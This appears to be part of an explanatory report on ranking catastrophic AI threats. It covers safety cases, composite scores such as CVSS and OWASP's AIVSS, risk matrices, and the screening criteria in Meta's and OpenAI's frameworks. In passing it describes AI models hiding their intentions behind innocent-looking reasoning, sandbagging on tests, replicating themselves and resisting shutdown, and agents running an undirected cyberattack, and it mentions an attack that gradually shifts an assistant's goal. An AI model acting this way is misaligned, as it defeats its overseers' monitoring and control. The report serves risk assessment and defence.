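Developers can slow the decline by changing how they train models. OpenAI recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If graders reward innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to write it regardless of what it is about to do.

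### Safety cases

A developer that relies on several imperfect defences has to show that together they are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

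A safety case links the defences to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, but isn't a defence itself. Stelling and colleagues found this link largely missing from the 12 policies they read. They note that the usual argument in a safety case for advanced AI is that the model can't do the harm, that other measures would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try.

The three arguments that a model is safe depend on defences of different maturity. The argument that it can't cause the harm stops holding as models improve, and OpenAI can no longer make it about Astra and cyberattacks. The argument that other measures would stop the model relies partly on monitoring, which has become harder. The case for safety therefore depends more on the argument that the model is unlikely to try, and the methods behind that argument are still immature.

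OpenAI began moving towards safety cases after the Hugging Face intrusion. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI models are too complex, and change too much with each new level of capability, for safety arguments to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers would review each document and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines covered only these training runs, not the use of finished models. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to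 employee use and another before public release.

Managers who can veto a training run still work for the company that wants to finish it, so rung 6 requires outside checks. OpenAI made a start on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is progress, because none of the 12 policies in the SaferAI study had promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. But Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the chief executive's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

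### Does an immature defence make a threat a higher priority?

Low mitigation maturity can be a reason to rank a threat higher or lower, so it isn't obvious whether a threat with no known defence should rank above one with a good defence that few people use.

One reading is that a threat with no known defence should rank higher because it leaves more residual risk. Some cybersecurity scores do this, rating a flaw higher while no official fix exists. The other reading is that money should go where it does the most good, and an extra million dollars may do very little if nobody knows what to try.

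People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the benefit of solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar, or in this case an extra million dollars, would increase the resources. Multiplying the three gives the benefit of the extra money. The figures below are invented:

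| | Known defence, little used | No known defence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths that a full solution would prevent | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Importance: deaths prevented per 1% of the problem solved | 10 | 40 |
| Current spending | $50 million | $20 million |
| Neglectedness: increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 2% | 5% |
| Tractability: share of the problem solved per 1% increase | 0.5% | 0.02% |
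| Deaths prevented by the extra $1 million | 10 × 0.5 × 2 = 10 | 40 × 0.02 × 5 = 4 |

The threat with no known defence ranks first by 4 to 1 on residual risk, but the other threat ranks first by 10 to 4 on the return on extra money. Both rankings are valid because they are useful for different decisions. A company deciding whether to continue training a model needs to know how much risk remains, while a funder choosing between two grants needs to know what each grant would achieve.

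The scheme doesn't always favour mature defences. Fields where nobody knows what to do often have few people working in them, so low maturity tends to both reduce tractability and increase neglectedness. If other funders raised spending on the known defence to $200 million and nothing else changed, an extra $1 million would increase spending by only 0.5% and prevent 2.5 deaths. The threat with no known defence would then rank first on both readings.

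Tractability is also the figure people know least about, and the ranking depends heavily on it. In the table, a tractability of 0.02% could represent a $20 million research programme with a 4% chance of finding a defence that prevents half the deaths. Excluding the cost of using the defence, the programme would prevent 80 deaths on average, or 4 per million dollars. With a 10% chance of success, it would prevent 10 deaths per million dollars and tie with the known defence. Experts who agree about everything else could easily disagree about whether the chance is 4% or 10%, and a small pilot study might be the cheapest way to find out.

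Raters should therefore describe maturity without scoring it, and let whoever uses the rating decide whether greater maturity raises or lowers a threat's priority. Turning it into points would make that decision for everyone. It might also count existing defences twice, because an estimate of residual risk already includes them. Separate estimates with and without further mitigation, like those in the Delphi study, show the effect of that mitigation.

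A low return on research is no reason to drop a threat from the list. If a $20 million programme has a 4% chance of finding a defence, there is a 96% chance that the threat will still be undefended when the money runs out. That makes restraint more important, because a company can delay a dangerous model without knowing how to make it safe.

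## Combining the ratings into one score or ranking

Before a funder can use the four ratings to decide which threat to work on first, someone has to choose a rule for turning them into a ranking. When one threat is worse on some dimensions and another is worse on the rest, the choice of rule can determine which ranks first.

### Three threats and several winners

The threats below are invented, and all three would do the same amount of harm. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, and higher numbers mean more cause for concern. The last column therefore rates the gap in defences rather than their maturity, so a 5 means nobody knows of a defence that might work.

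| Threat | Irreversibility | Evidence | Imminence | Mitigation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

A is a well-documented problem that is already here, but people can repair most of the damage. C would be permanent and has no known defence, though the case for it still rests only on argument. B is hard to undo and rates in the middle on the other three criteria.

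A weighted sum multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, A scores 14 and B and C each score 13. The weights determine how much a higher rating in one column offsets a lower rating in another. If irreversibility counts double, one extra level of irreversibility makes up for two levels of evidence, and C leads with 18. A committee that considers each column less important than the one before it might choose weights of 6, 4, 2 and 1, and B would then lead with 45. Each of the three threats can therefore rank first under weights that would look sensible in a policy document.

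Multiplying the ratings together puts B first with 108, because one very low rating greatly reduces a product and B has none. C scores 50, but it would score 150 and take the lead if its evidence rating rose from 1 to 3. Ordinary weights don't change this ranking, since doubling every irreversibility rating doubles all three scores. Multiplication makes most sense when the result is an amount of something. A yearly chance times a number of deaths gives expected deaths per year, but irreversibility times imminence isn't an amount of anything.

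Strict priority ranks threats on one dimension and uses the next only to break ties. With irreversibility first, the order is C, B, A. This suits someone who believes that no amount of evidence or urgency makes a recoverable harm as important as a permanent one. But it ignores almost all of the ratings. On the illustrative irreversibility scale, it would rank endless junk mail above a deadly chemical attack, unless severity were compared first.

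The last option is to publish the four ratings as a profile without combining them. Some pairs of threats can still be ranked. If one threat is rated at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it dominates the other, and any sensible rule would rank it higher. None of the three threats here dominates another, and dominance is generally uncommon. If raters filled in the four columns at random, one threat would dominate the other in only about 26% of pairs.

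| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 14 | 13 | 13 | A |
| Sum with irreversibility counted twice | 16 | 17 | 18 | C |
| Sum with weights of 6, 4, 2 and 1 | 44 | 45 | 43 | B |
| Sum without evidence | 9 | 10 | 12 | C |
| Product | 100 | 108 | 50 | B |
| Strict priority for irreversibility | 2 | 4 | 5 | C |

Leaving out evidence moves A from first place to last. Reporting evidence beside the score, as a statement of confidence, will therefore often produce a very different ranking from adding it to the score.

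### CVSS: a base score with small corrections

Computer security has long experience with composite scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software from 0 to 10, and security teams use it to decide which ones to fix first. Its version 3.1 begins with a base score, which depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage that would do. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* shows how three further ratings then adjust it:

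adjusted score = base score × exploit code maturity × remediation level × report confidence

The result is rounded up to one decimal place. Two of the three multipliers closely resemble dimensions used here to rate AI threats. The third, report confidence, reflects how certain it is that the flaw is real.

| Multiplier | Similar to | Highest value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code maturity | Evidence of harm | 1, attackers have reliable tools | 0.91, nobody has shown a working attack |
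| Remediation level | Mitigation maturity | 1, no fix exists | 0.95, an official fix exists |
| Report confidence | Confidence in the evidence | 1, confirmed | 0.92, unknown |

At their lowest, the three multiply to 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.92 ≈ 0.795, so together they can lower the score by only about 20%. A flaw with a base score of 9.8 would still get 7.8 even if nobody had exploited it, it had an official fix and it might not be real. It would rank above a confirmed flaw with a base score of 7.5 that criminals exploit every day and nobody can fix.

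The advantage of CVSS's narrow range over the plain product is that a single low rating can't greatly reduce a serious flaw's score. In the example, raising the evidence rating from 1 to 5 multiplies a threat's score by five, while the equivalent change in CVSS alters the score by about 10%.

The numbers in the formula came from human judgement. The group that maintains CVSS assigned real flaws to severity bands, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those bands, allowing an error of up to half a point. This is a reasonable way to choose weights because the group could compare the results with cases it understood, but nobody has a similar collection of past AI catastrophes.

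Version 4.0, from 2023, dropped remediation level and report confidence. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, an official overview, gives little explanation beyond saying that the threat metrics are now simpler and clearer. Security companies have given more specific reasons, though these are their own interpretations. Finite State's *All you need is exploit maturity* claims that users almost always chose the same values for both ratings. Hive Pro (2023) considers report confidence too subjective. It also argues that whether a fix exists belongs with the ratings that describe a user's own systems, because it isn't a fact about the threat.

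Finite State's point is relevant to AI threats. If raters give nearly every catastrophic threat a 4 or 5 for its mitigation gap, adding that column raises all the totals and hardly changes the order. The gap may still be worth recording, because funders want to know what the defences lack.

The new version of CVSS still includes exploit maturity. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, the association that owns CVSS, the score falls if someone confirms that nobody has exploited the flaw or published a way to do so. If users have no information, the calculation uses the worst case, so a company can't lower its score by choosing not to look.

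CVSS v4.0 also has a rating for irreversibility. It is one of several supplemental ratings that add information but don't change the final score (FIRST, *CVSS v4.0 User Guide*, 2023). Rapid7 (2023) lists its three levels: the system recovers automatically, a person has to restore it, or nobody can restore it.

CVSS combines some ratings and leaves others as a profile. It publishes each score with a short code, called a vector string, that lists the ratings behind it. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, there are thousands of possible codes but only 101 possible scores. Very different flaws can therefore get the same score, but readers can look at the code to see why a flaw scored 7.5.

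### OWASP's scores for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has extended CVSS to AI agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from March 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS base score and raises it according to how much freedom the agent has. The formula is:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

*B* is the base score. *F* is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for traits such as how far it acts without human approval, which tools it can use and whether it remembers earlier sessions. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

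In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1. The agent's ratings add up to 6.5 and *T* is 0.97, so the formula adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 5.0 points. With no defences, the final score is 7.1, which raises the flaw's severity from "low" to "high". OWASP recommends that the company respond to such cases by limiting what the agent can do instead of concentrating on the flaw itself. This advice is sensible, but following it requires seeing the ten ratings, which assessors don't have to report.

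The formula has two odd consequences. If all ten ratings are 1 and attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the added amount is 10 − *B*, so even a trivial flaw scores 10 if it is undefended. Evidence also affects the scores of minor flaws much more than those of major ones. Changing *T* from 0.97 to 0.5 lowers the assistant example from 7.1 to 4.7, but lowers OWASP's example of an agent misusing its tools, which has a base score of 9.4, only from 9.9 to 9.7.

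Strong defences reduce an AIVSS score by 33%, whereas an official fix reduced a CVSS 3.1 score by only 5%. A flaw with even partial defences can score at most 8.3, which is below the "critical" band that begins at 9.0. With strong defences the maximum is 6.7, or "medium". A group of experts agreed on the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences. OWASP calls it provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations have reported how well their defences work.

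OWASP's ten worked examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but final scores only from 7.1 to 10.0, a narrowing called range compression. The base scores would have spread the examples over four bands, but the final scores make seven "critical" and three "high". OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the scores give a company little help in deciding which of these quite different problems to start with. High scores are partly to be expected, because OWASP chose the ten as core risks and assumed no defences.

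An earlier description of the project, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, gave the lowest score, 0.0, both to systems with no known vulnerability and to systems with formally proven resistance. An untested system could therefore score the same as one proved secure. In version 0.8, a 0 instead means that the agent lacks a feature, such as memory between sessions. A weaker form of the problem remains in *T*, because a flaw with no known attack gets only half the usual increase, whether or not anyone has looked for an attack. The default value of 0.97 reduces this problem, since an assessor has to choose the lower value deliberately.

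### A weighted sum and a product in practice

AIRA-F is a draft scheme that someone with a medical background proposed on an internet forum, after a company didn't respond to a report of a chatbot's safety failure. Its score is a weighted sum of seven factors, each rated from 1 to 4. The weight is 2 for physical safety, mental health and harm to vulnerable people, 1.5 for how easily the harm can happen by accident, and 1 for legal consequences, weak safeguards and effects on society.

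The weights add up to 10.5, so scores can run from 10.5 to 42. But the proposal gives a maximum of 30, with "low risk" from 1 to 8 and "medium risk" from 9 to 16. A chatbot's answer to a question about the weather, rated lowest on every factor, would score 10.5 and be a medium risk that needs a review within 90 days. An answer rated 3 on every factor would score 31.5, above the stated maximum. The author asked for comments on the draft, and moving the bands would solve this.

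A deeper problem is that low ratings can cancel out a very high one. An answer rated 4 for physical safety, the maximum, which means a risk of death, and 1 for everything else would score 16.5, less than a fifth of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. In practice the other ratings would probably be higher too, but a scheme shouldn't depend on that. One solution is a floor, such as a rule that any risk of death makes the result at least "high". Pass-or-fail criteria also avoid the problem, because a good result on one criterion can't make up for failing another.

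Engineers have multiplied ratings together for decades in failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a part could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how likely their checks are to miss it. The product of the three ratings is a score from 1 to 1,000. Suppose a brake failure gets 10, 2 and 3, and a rattling door gets 3, 7 and 5. The brakes score 60 and the door scores 105, so a team that started with the highest score would fix the door before the brakes.

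The scale is also much coarser than it looks, because only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. In a joint 2019 handbook, American and German car industry bodies replaced the product with a table. Engineers now look up each combination of ratings in the table, which gives severity the most influence. A table takes longer to write than a formula, but the people who write it have to decide explicitly whether a brake failure matters more than a rattle.

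### Arithmetic on ordered levels

Adding ordinal ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5, but the anchors don't establish this.

The ranking of the three invented threats depends on this assumption. If the step from level 2 to level 3 is twice as big as the others, the labels for the five levels should be 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. With the same judgements from the raters, the sums become 16 for A, 17 for B and 15 for C, so B replaces A at the top.

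Products are even more fragile, because they also depend on which end of the scale is 1. Many schemes use 1 for the worst level, so the lowest product marks the most worrying threat. Reversing the scales in this way gives A a score of 4 × 1 × 1 × 4 = 16, C a score of 20 and B a score of 54. The order changes from B, A, C to A, C, B, which moves B from first to last even though the judgments behind the ratings are the same.

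Averaging ratings assumes that the levels are equally spaced. This is a problem for the mean severity scores that expert panels often report, but not for strict priority or dominance, which use only the order of the levels. OWASP warns users never to average AIVSS scores, because the distance from 5 to 6 isn't the same as the distance from 9 to 10. This is good advice, but the AIVSS formula has the same problem, since it adds up ten ordinal ratings.

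Arithmetic on ratings is valid when the levels stand for known quantities. For example, severity levels 1 to 5 could mean 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, and likelihood levels 1 to 5 could mean 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% a year. A threat at severity 4 and likelihood 3 would then cause 100 expected deaths a year, and so would one at severity 5 and likelihood 2. Adding the levels correctly gives both threats a score of 7, while multiplying them gives 12 and 10, which wrongly suggests a difference. Because each level is ten times the one below, adding levels is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, and multiplying levels is meaningless. Raters could use scales like these for severity and for the time until a threat arrives, but irreversibility and evidence have no comparable unit.

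### Cox's results on risk matrices

A risk matrix avoids explicit arithmetic but has related faults. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (e.g. fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Such a matrix often gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes and sometimes rates the smaller risk higher.

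The small matrix at the beginning of this subject is an example of that last mistake. It rates a threat "high" if its yearly chance is above 10% and it would kill between 1 and 1,000 people, and "medium" if its chance is under 1% and it would kill more than 1,000.

| Threat | Chance per year | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11% | 2 | High | 0.22 |
| Y | 0.9% | 1,000,000 | Medium | 9,000 |

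The matrix ranks X above Y, although Y's expected death toll is about 41,000 times as large. X and Y are extreme cases within their cells, but catastrophic AI threats also tend to be extreme cases within the open-ended "over 1,000 deaths" column.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when more damaging risks are less likely. This can happen even in a matrix with two levels on each axis and cut-offs at a 50% chance and at half the worst possible damage. In this matrix, a risk is "low" if it is under both cut-offs and "medium" if it is over one.

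| Risk | Chance | Damage, as a share of the worst case | Rating | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% | Medium | 3.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 15% | Medium | 9% |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | Low | 14% |
| 4 | 30% | 45% | Low | 13.5% |

Both "medium" risks are smaller than both "low" ones, so the matrix gets all four comparisons wrong. Tossing a coin would get about two right. AI threats probably follow a similar pattern, since minor incidents are already common and nobody has seen a catastrophe. A matrix that worked well for factory accidents may therefore not work for AI threats, though this doesn't mean every matrix would rank them backwards.

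### Counting the same fact twice

Even with perfect scales, a sum can mislead if two dimensions partly measure the same thing. Suppose someone splits irreversibility into two columns, one for whether people can stop the process and one for whether they can repair the damage, and each threat gets the same rating in both. This doubles the weight of irreversibility, perhaps without that person noticing, and raises the totals to 16 for A, 17 for B and 18 for C.

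DREAD, an older scheme for rating security threats, adds up scores from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Three of the five describe how easy the attack is: whether it works every time, how much skill it takes and how easily someone could find the flaw. An easy attack can therefore get 30 of the 50 points from these three scores, however little damage it would do.

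Dimensions can also overlap even when their names differ. Threats with strong evidence are often already here, so evidence and imminence tend to rise together, as they do for A. If the four ratings vary equally and only these two are correlated, with a correlation of 0.8, the two account for 64% of the variance in the total instead of half, and the ranking mostly reflects which threats are already here.

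A correlation between two ratings doesn't prove that a scheme counts anything twice, though. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but they measure different things. If one fact changes two ratings, as a new vaccine might for an engineered virus, adding the ratings counts that fact twice. Multiplying them compounds the effect, so a fact that moves both ratings from 4 to 5 raises the score by 56%, compared with 25% if it moved only one.

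One of OWASP's examples fails this test. A defect leaves an agent's logs missing or wrong, so nobody can reconstruct an incident afterwards. The base score of 5.3 is for this defect, but OWASP also gives the agent the full 1.0 for opacity, explaining that the lack of visibility is the vulnerability itself. Without that opacity rating, the final score would be 7.8 instead of 8.3. The threat is "high" either way, but half a point could change the category of a threat closer to the boundary.

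Raters can remove most of these overlaps by separating the definitions more carefully, as they can for irreversibility and mitigation. If two ratings still overlap, raters can average them before adding them to the rest, provided they also report both.

### What defenders of scoring reply

People who use scores and matrices know most of these objections, and they have some good answers.

One reason to combine the ratings is that choosing without a combined score is usually worse. A minister with ten threats on a list and money to address three would still weigh irreversibility against evidence, but without writing down how. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often predicts outcomes, such as students' grades, better than experts' overall judgement does. The same might be true for AI threats.

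This is a serious argument for scoring in general, but it applies poorly to catastrophes. Researchers could check the predictions about students against real grades and confirm that each factor was counted in the right direction, but nobody can check a ranking of catastrophes that way. It isn't even clear that more evidence of harm should raise a threat's priority, since a well-documented threat may already have plenty of people working on it.

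Another reply is that designers can avoid the worst errors. Cox himself proposed conditions that a matrix should meet, including that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The small matrix above fails this condition, because a "high" threat can have as few as 0.1 expected deaths a year while a "low" one can have nearly 10. This happens mainly because the middle column runs from 1 death to 1,000. Narrower columns would help, but raters would need to make more precise estimates.

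The two sides differ most over precision. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, who have written about measuring cybersecurity risk, argue that matrices add their own errors to those of the experts, and that quantitative methods from other fields already work for problems just as complex. They are probably right about threats with a record of past losses, such as online fraud. Defenders of matrices answer that they are meant for cases where nobody can estimate the chance or the damage accurately. This is true of most catastrophic AI threats, for which a calculated 3.7% can be as much a guess as the word "possible". But a combined score such as 7.1 is too precise for inputs that vague.

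A third reply is that users can test whether the choice of rule matters in a few minutes with a spreadsheet. Suppose raters add a fourth threat, D, with ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 4. D leads with a sum of 17, a product of 320 and, if evidence is left out, a sum of 13. It also leads when irreversibility has strict priority, because it ties with C and then wins on evidence. A funder can therefore put D first without settling any argument about weights. The order of A, B and C depends entirely on the rule, so the funder has to decide what matters most for this decision. Counting which threat wins under the most rules doesn't help, because the result depends on which rules are included.

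For that kind of decision, a table or decision tree may be more useful than a formula. OWASP is working on one to go with its scores, based on a method that uses a series of questions to decide how quickly an organisation should respond to a flaw. A funder of AI safety research could similarly start on a defence now if the threat is irreversible and the defence takes longer to build than the time left. If the threat is irreversible but the evidence is weak and there is time to spare, the funder could pay for a test first. C might then get money for a test and A money for wider use of an existing defence, without anyone having to decide whether C's 5 for irreversibility should count for more than A's 5 for evidence.

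## Pass-or-fail criteria in company policies and EU law

A company can rate threats without weights or formulas by requiring each one to pass every test on a short list. Meta did this in its February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. OpenAI followed in April with a slightly longer list in its *Preparedness Framework*, and credited Meta's policy in a footnote as one influence. EU law uses some of the same criteria but doesn't require a threat to meet all of them. The two approaches can produce different lists of threats. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking AI persuasion under its framework, while the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess it.

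### Meta's four criteria and OpenAI's five

Meta's policy covers outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI uses "severe" instead of "catastrophic" and adds "measurable".

| Criterion | What it tests | Example of a threat it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Whether anyone can trace a path from the AI capability to the harm | A chatbot somehow causes an earthquake |
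| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Whether the company can test for the capability behind the harm | AI help with nuclear weapons, which nobody can fully study without classified information |
| Catastrophic or severe | Whether the harm would be large enough | Deepfake scams that cost $5 billion in total |
| Net new | Whether the harm would be out of reach without frontier AI | An army uses chemical weapons it already has |
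| Instantaneous or irremediable | Whether the harm would come too fast, or too surely, for people to step in | Fraud that grows slowly and that banks could stop with stricter checks |

For the first criterion, OpenAI must be able to identify a "causal pathway" to severe harm. Companies use threat modelling to find these pathways, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as systematically working out who might use a model to do harm and how. An argument is enough, so a threat on the lowest rung of the evidence ladder can meet this criterion. OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Meta's version is a little stricter because Meta must also define a scenario it could simulate.

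OpenAI's criteria for plausibility and severity are nearly the same. The severity criterion requires a plausible threat model that leads to severe harm, and tracing the pathway for the plausibility criterion already produces one. Meta's definition of a catastrophic outcome partly repeats its last criterion by mentioning potentially irreversible harm.

The measurability criterion matters in practice because OpenAI ties its safeguards to capability thresholds, and a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But whether a threat is measurable depends on what tests exist as well as on the threat itself. A threat could fail the criterion one year and pass it the next because someone had invented a better test, even though the danger hadn't changed.

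A harm that people can already cause still counts as "net new" if AI allows it on a larger scale, at a lower cost or by a less capable attacker. OpenAI makes the comparison with tools from around 2021, before frontier AI, instead of with last year's tools. Suppose an attack cost $10 million in 2021, a first model cuts the cost to $1 million, and each of the next two models cuts it by another 20%, to $640,000. The third model makes only a modest difference compared with the second, but the attack is now 94% cheaper than in 2021. If the baseline moved every year, a company could approve many small increases in risk without noticing how large the total increase had become.

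None of the criteria covers imminence or requires documented harm. Only the last one concerns mitigation, specifically whether anyone could remedy the harm.

### Instantaneous or irremediable

An outcome passes OpenAI's last criterion if people feel the severe harm immediately, or if the harm is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. Only harms that are both slow and remediable fail.

| | People could still prevent or repair the harm | Nobody could |
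|---|---|---|
| The harm follows at once | Passes: an attack on stock exchanges costs $300 billion, and the economy recovers within a year | Passes: a chemical attack kills 3,000 people |
| The harm builds up slowly | Fails: fraud costs $20 billion a year for ten years, though banks could stop it | Passes: a virus spreads for months and no vaccine is possible |

If half of all threats were immediate, half were irremediable and the two properties were independent, 75% would pass OpenAI's test, which requires only one of the two. If OpenAI required both, 25% would pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence of irreversibility. The attack on stock exchanges and human extinction both pass, though the attack would get a 2 on the illustrative irreversibility scale and extinction would get a 5.

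The "or" makes more sense given that OpenAI describes the five criteria as identifying capabilities for which it should "prepare in advance". A company can safely wait for the first case only if the harm is slow enough to allow a response and people can remedy it. The criterion therefore works fairly well for deciding whether to prepare early, but it can't show which of two threats is harder to undo.

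Gradual loss of human influence is the threat for which it is least clear whether OpenAI's criterion is met. In the tax office that replaced its staff with AI, hiring would have reversed the change in the first six years but not in the seventh. The threat would therefore fail the criterion if assessed in an early year and pass if assessed once the process was complete. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify which to use, and none of the capabilities OpenAI tracks or researches deals directly with this threat.

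### Threats that left OpenAI's tracked list

OpenAI's first version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four tracked categories. The 2025 version rearranged them:

| Category in 2023 | Status since April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Chemical and biological capabilities are tracked; nuclear and radiological ones are a research category |
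| Model autonomy | Self-improvement is tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication are research categories |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

OpenAI says that building nuclear weapons requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. These are reasons to doubt that OpenAI could measure the capability, and perhaps that AI would make much difference. OpenAI still expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and plans to research them first.

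OpenAI defines autonomous replication as a model surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and obtaining resources on its own, in a way that causes severe harm. OpenAI doesn't track it because it considers the threat models too immature. The definition also excludes cases where the model uses a capability that OpenAI already tracks, so a model that spread by hacking into servers would fall under cybersecurity. This avoids counting one threat twice, but it leaves only a small part of the danger in the replication category, which makes that category look less urgent than the whole threat is.

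OpenAI's decision on persuasion was the most disputed. The company says that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It mentions its work on standards and state laws for recording where content comes from. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

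The first reason depends on OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage but not damage to institutions. An AI-run campaign that permanently ended a country's free elections might therefore not count as severe, at least at first.

In his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the second reason. Under the 2023 version of the framework, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Mowshowitz argues that no society-wide response could cope with that, even with advance warning. He accepts that other teams and society can handle milder forms of persuasion, but thinks OpenAI should track the extreme form long before it becomes a problem. He also had o3, one of OpenAI's own models, assess the company's argument. Its answer recommended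 making persuasion at least a research category, though this is weak evidence.

Mowshowitz has the better argument about extreme persuasion. OpenAI's severity criterion requires only one plausible route to severe harm, and a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could presumably talk a laboratory worker into releasing a pathogen. Uncertainty about whether persuasion that strong is possible is a reason to study the threat, which is what the research categories are for.

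OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune, so a high persuasion rating could have blocked a release. Under the 2025 framework, no level of persuasive ability blocks a release by itself, although OpenAI's other rules still apply.

### Research categories as a reply to critics

OpenAI can answer part of the criticism by pointing out that a threat that fails the screen can still be studied as a research category. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for each research category, and to publish summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the policy.

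Some research categories already affect how OpenAI treats its models. If a model reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI is supposed to report on safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, because long-range autonomy could add to the danger. If a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, OpenAI is supposed to find a way around this or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities. For autonomous replication, the suggested response is only to convert it to a tracked category. No research category has its own High or Critical threshold, so none can trigger a halt in development by itself.

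The reply is therefore reasonable for nuclear weapons and autonomous replication but not for persuasion, which OpenAI put in neither group. In April 2025, OpenAI had at least named long-range autonomy as a danger, though it considered the category too immature to track. Fifteen months later, in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, agents carried out a cyberattack that no person had directed, which is close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

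Tracking also doesn't guarantee strong protection. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, with a more sensible structure. But he finds it "totally inadequate" for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He also objects that the policy commits OpenAI to very little, because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work.

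### The cost of requiring every criterion

A screen that requires a threat to meet every criterion can be strict even when each criterion looks lenient. Suppose a threat deserves tracking, and OpenAI's assessors are 80% likely to judge that it meets any given criterion. If the five judgements are independent, the threat has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five. With Meta's four criteria, the chance would be about 41%. For a five-part screen to let through 80% of the threats that deserve tracking, each part would have to let through about 96%.

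Assuming independence probably makes the pass rate look too low. If OpenAI's judgements on plausibility and severity always agreed, those two criteria would act as one, and 41% would pass. If all five judgements always agreed, 80% would pass. The pass rate is therefore likely to be between 33% and 80%, though it could be lower if some criteria conflict. For example, a harm that is easy to measure may be one that people already know how to cause without AI, and so not net new.

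A company could relax the rule instead of the criteria. The table below assumes 10 threats that deserve tracking, each with an 80% chance of meeting any given criterion, and 100 that don't, each with a 40% chance.

| A threat has to meet | Deserving threats tracked, out of 10 | Undeserving threats tracked, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| At least four | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| At least three | 9.4 | 31.7 |

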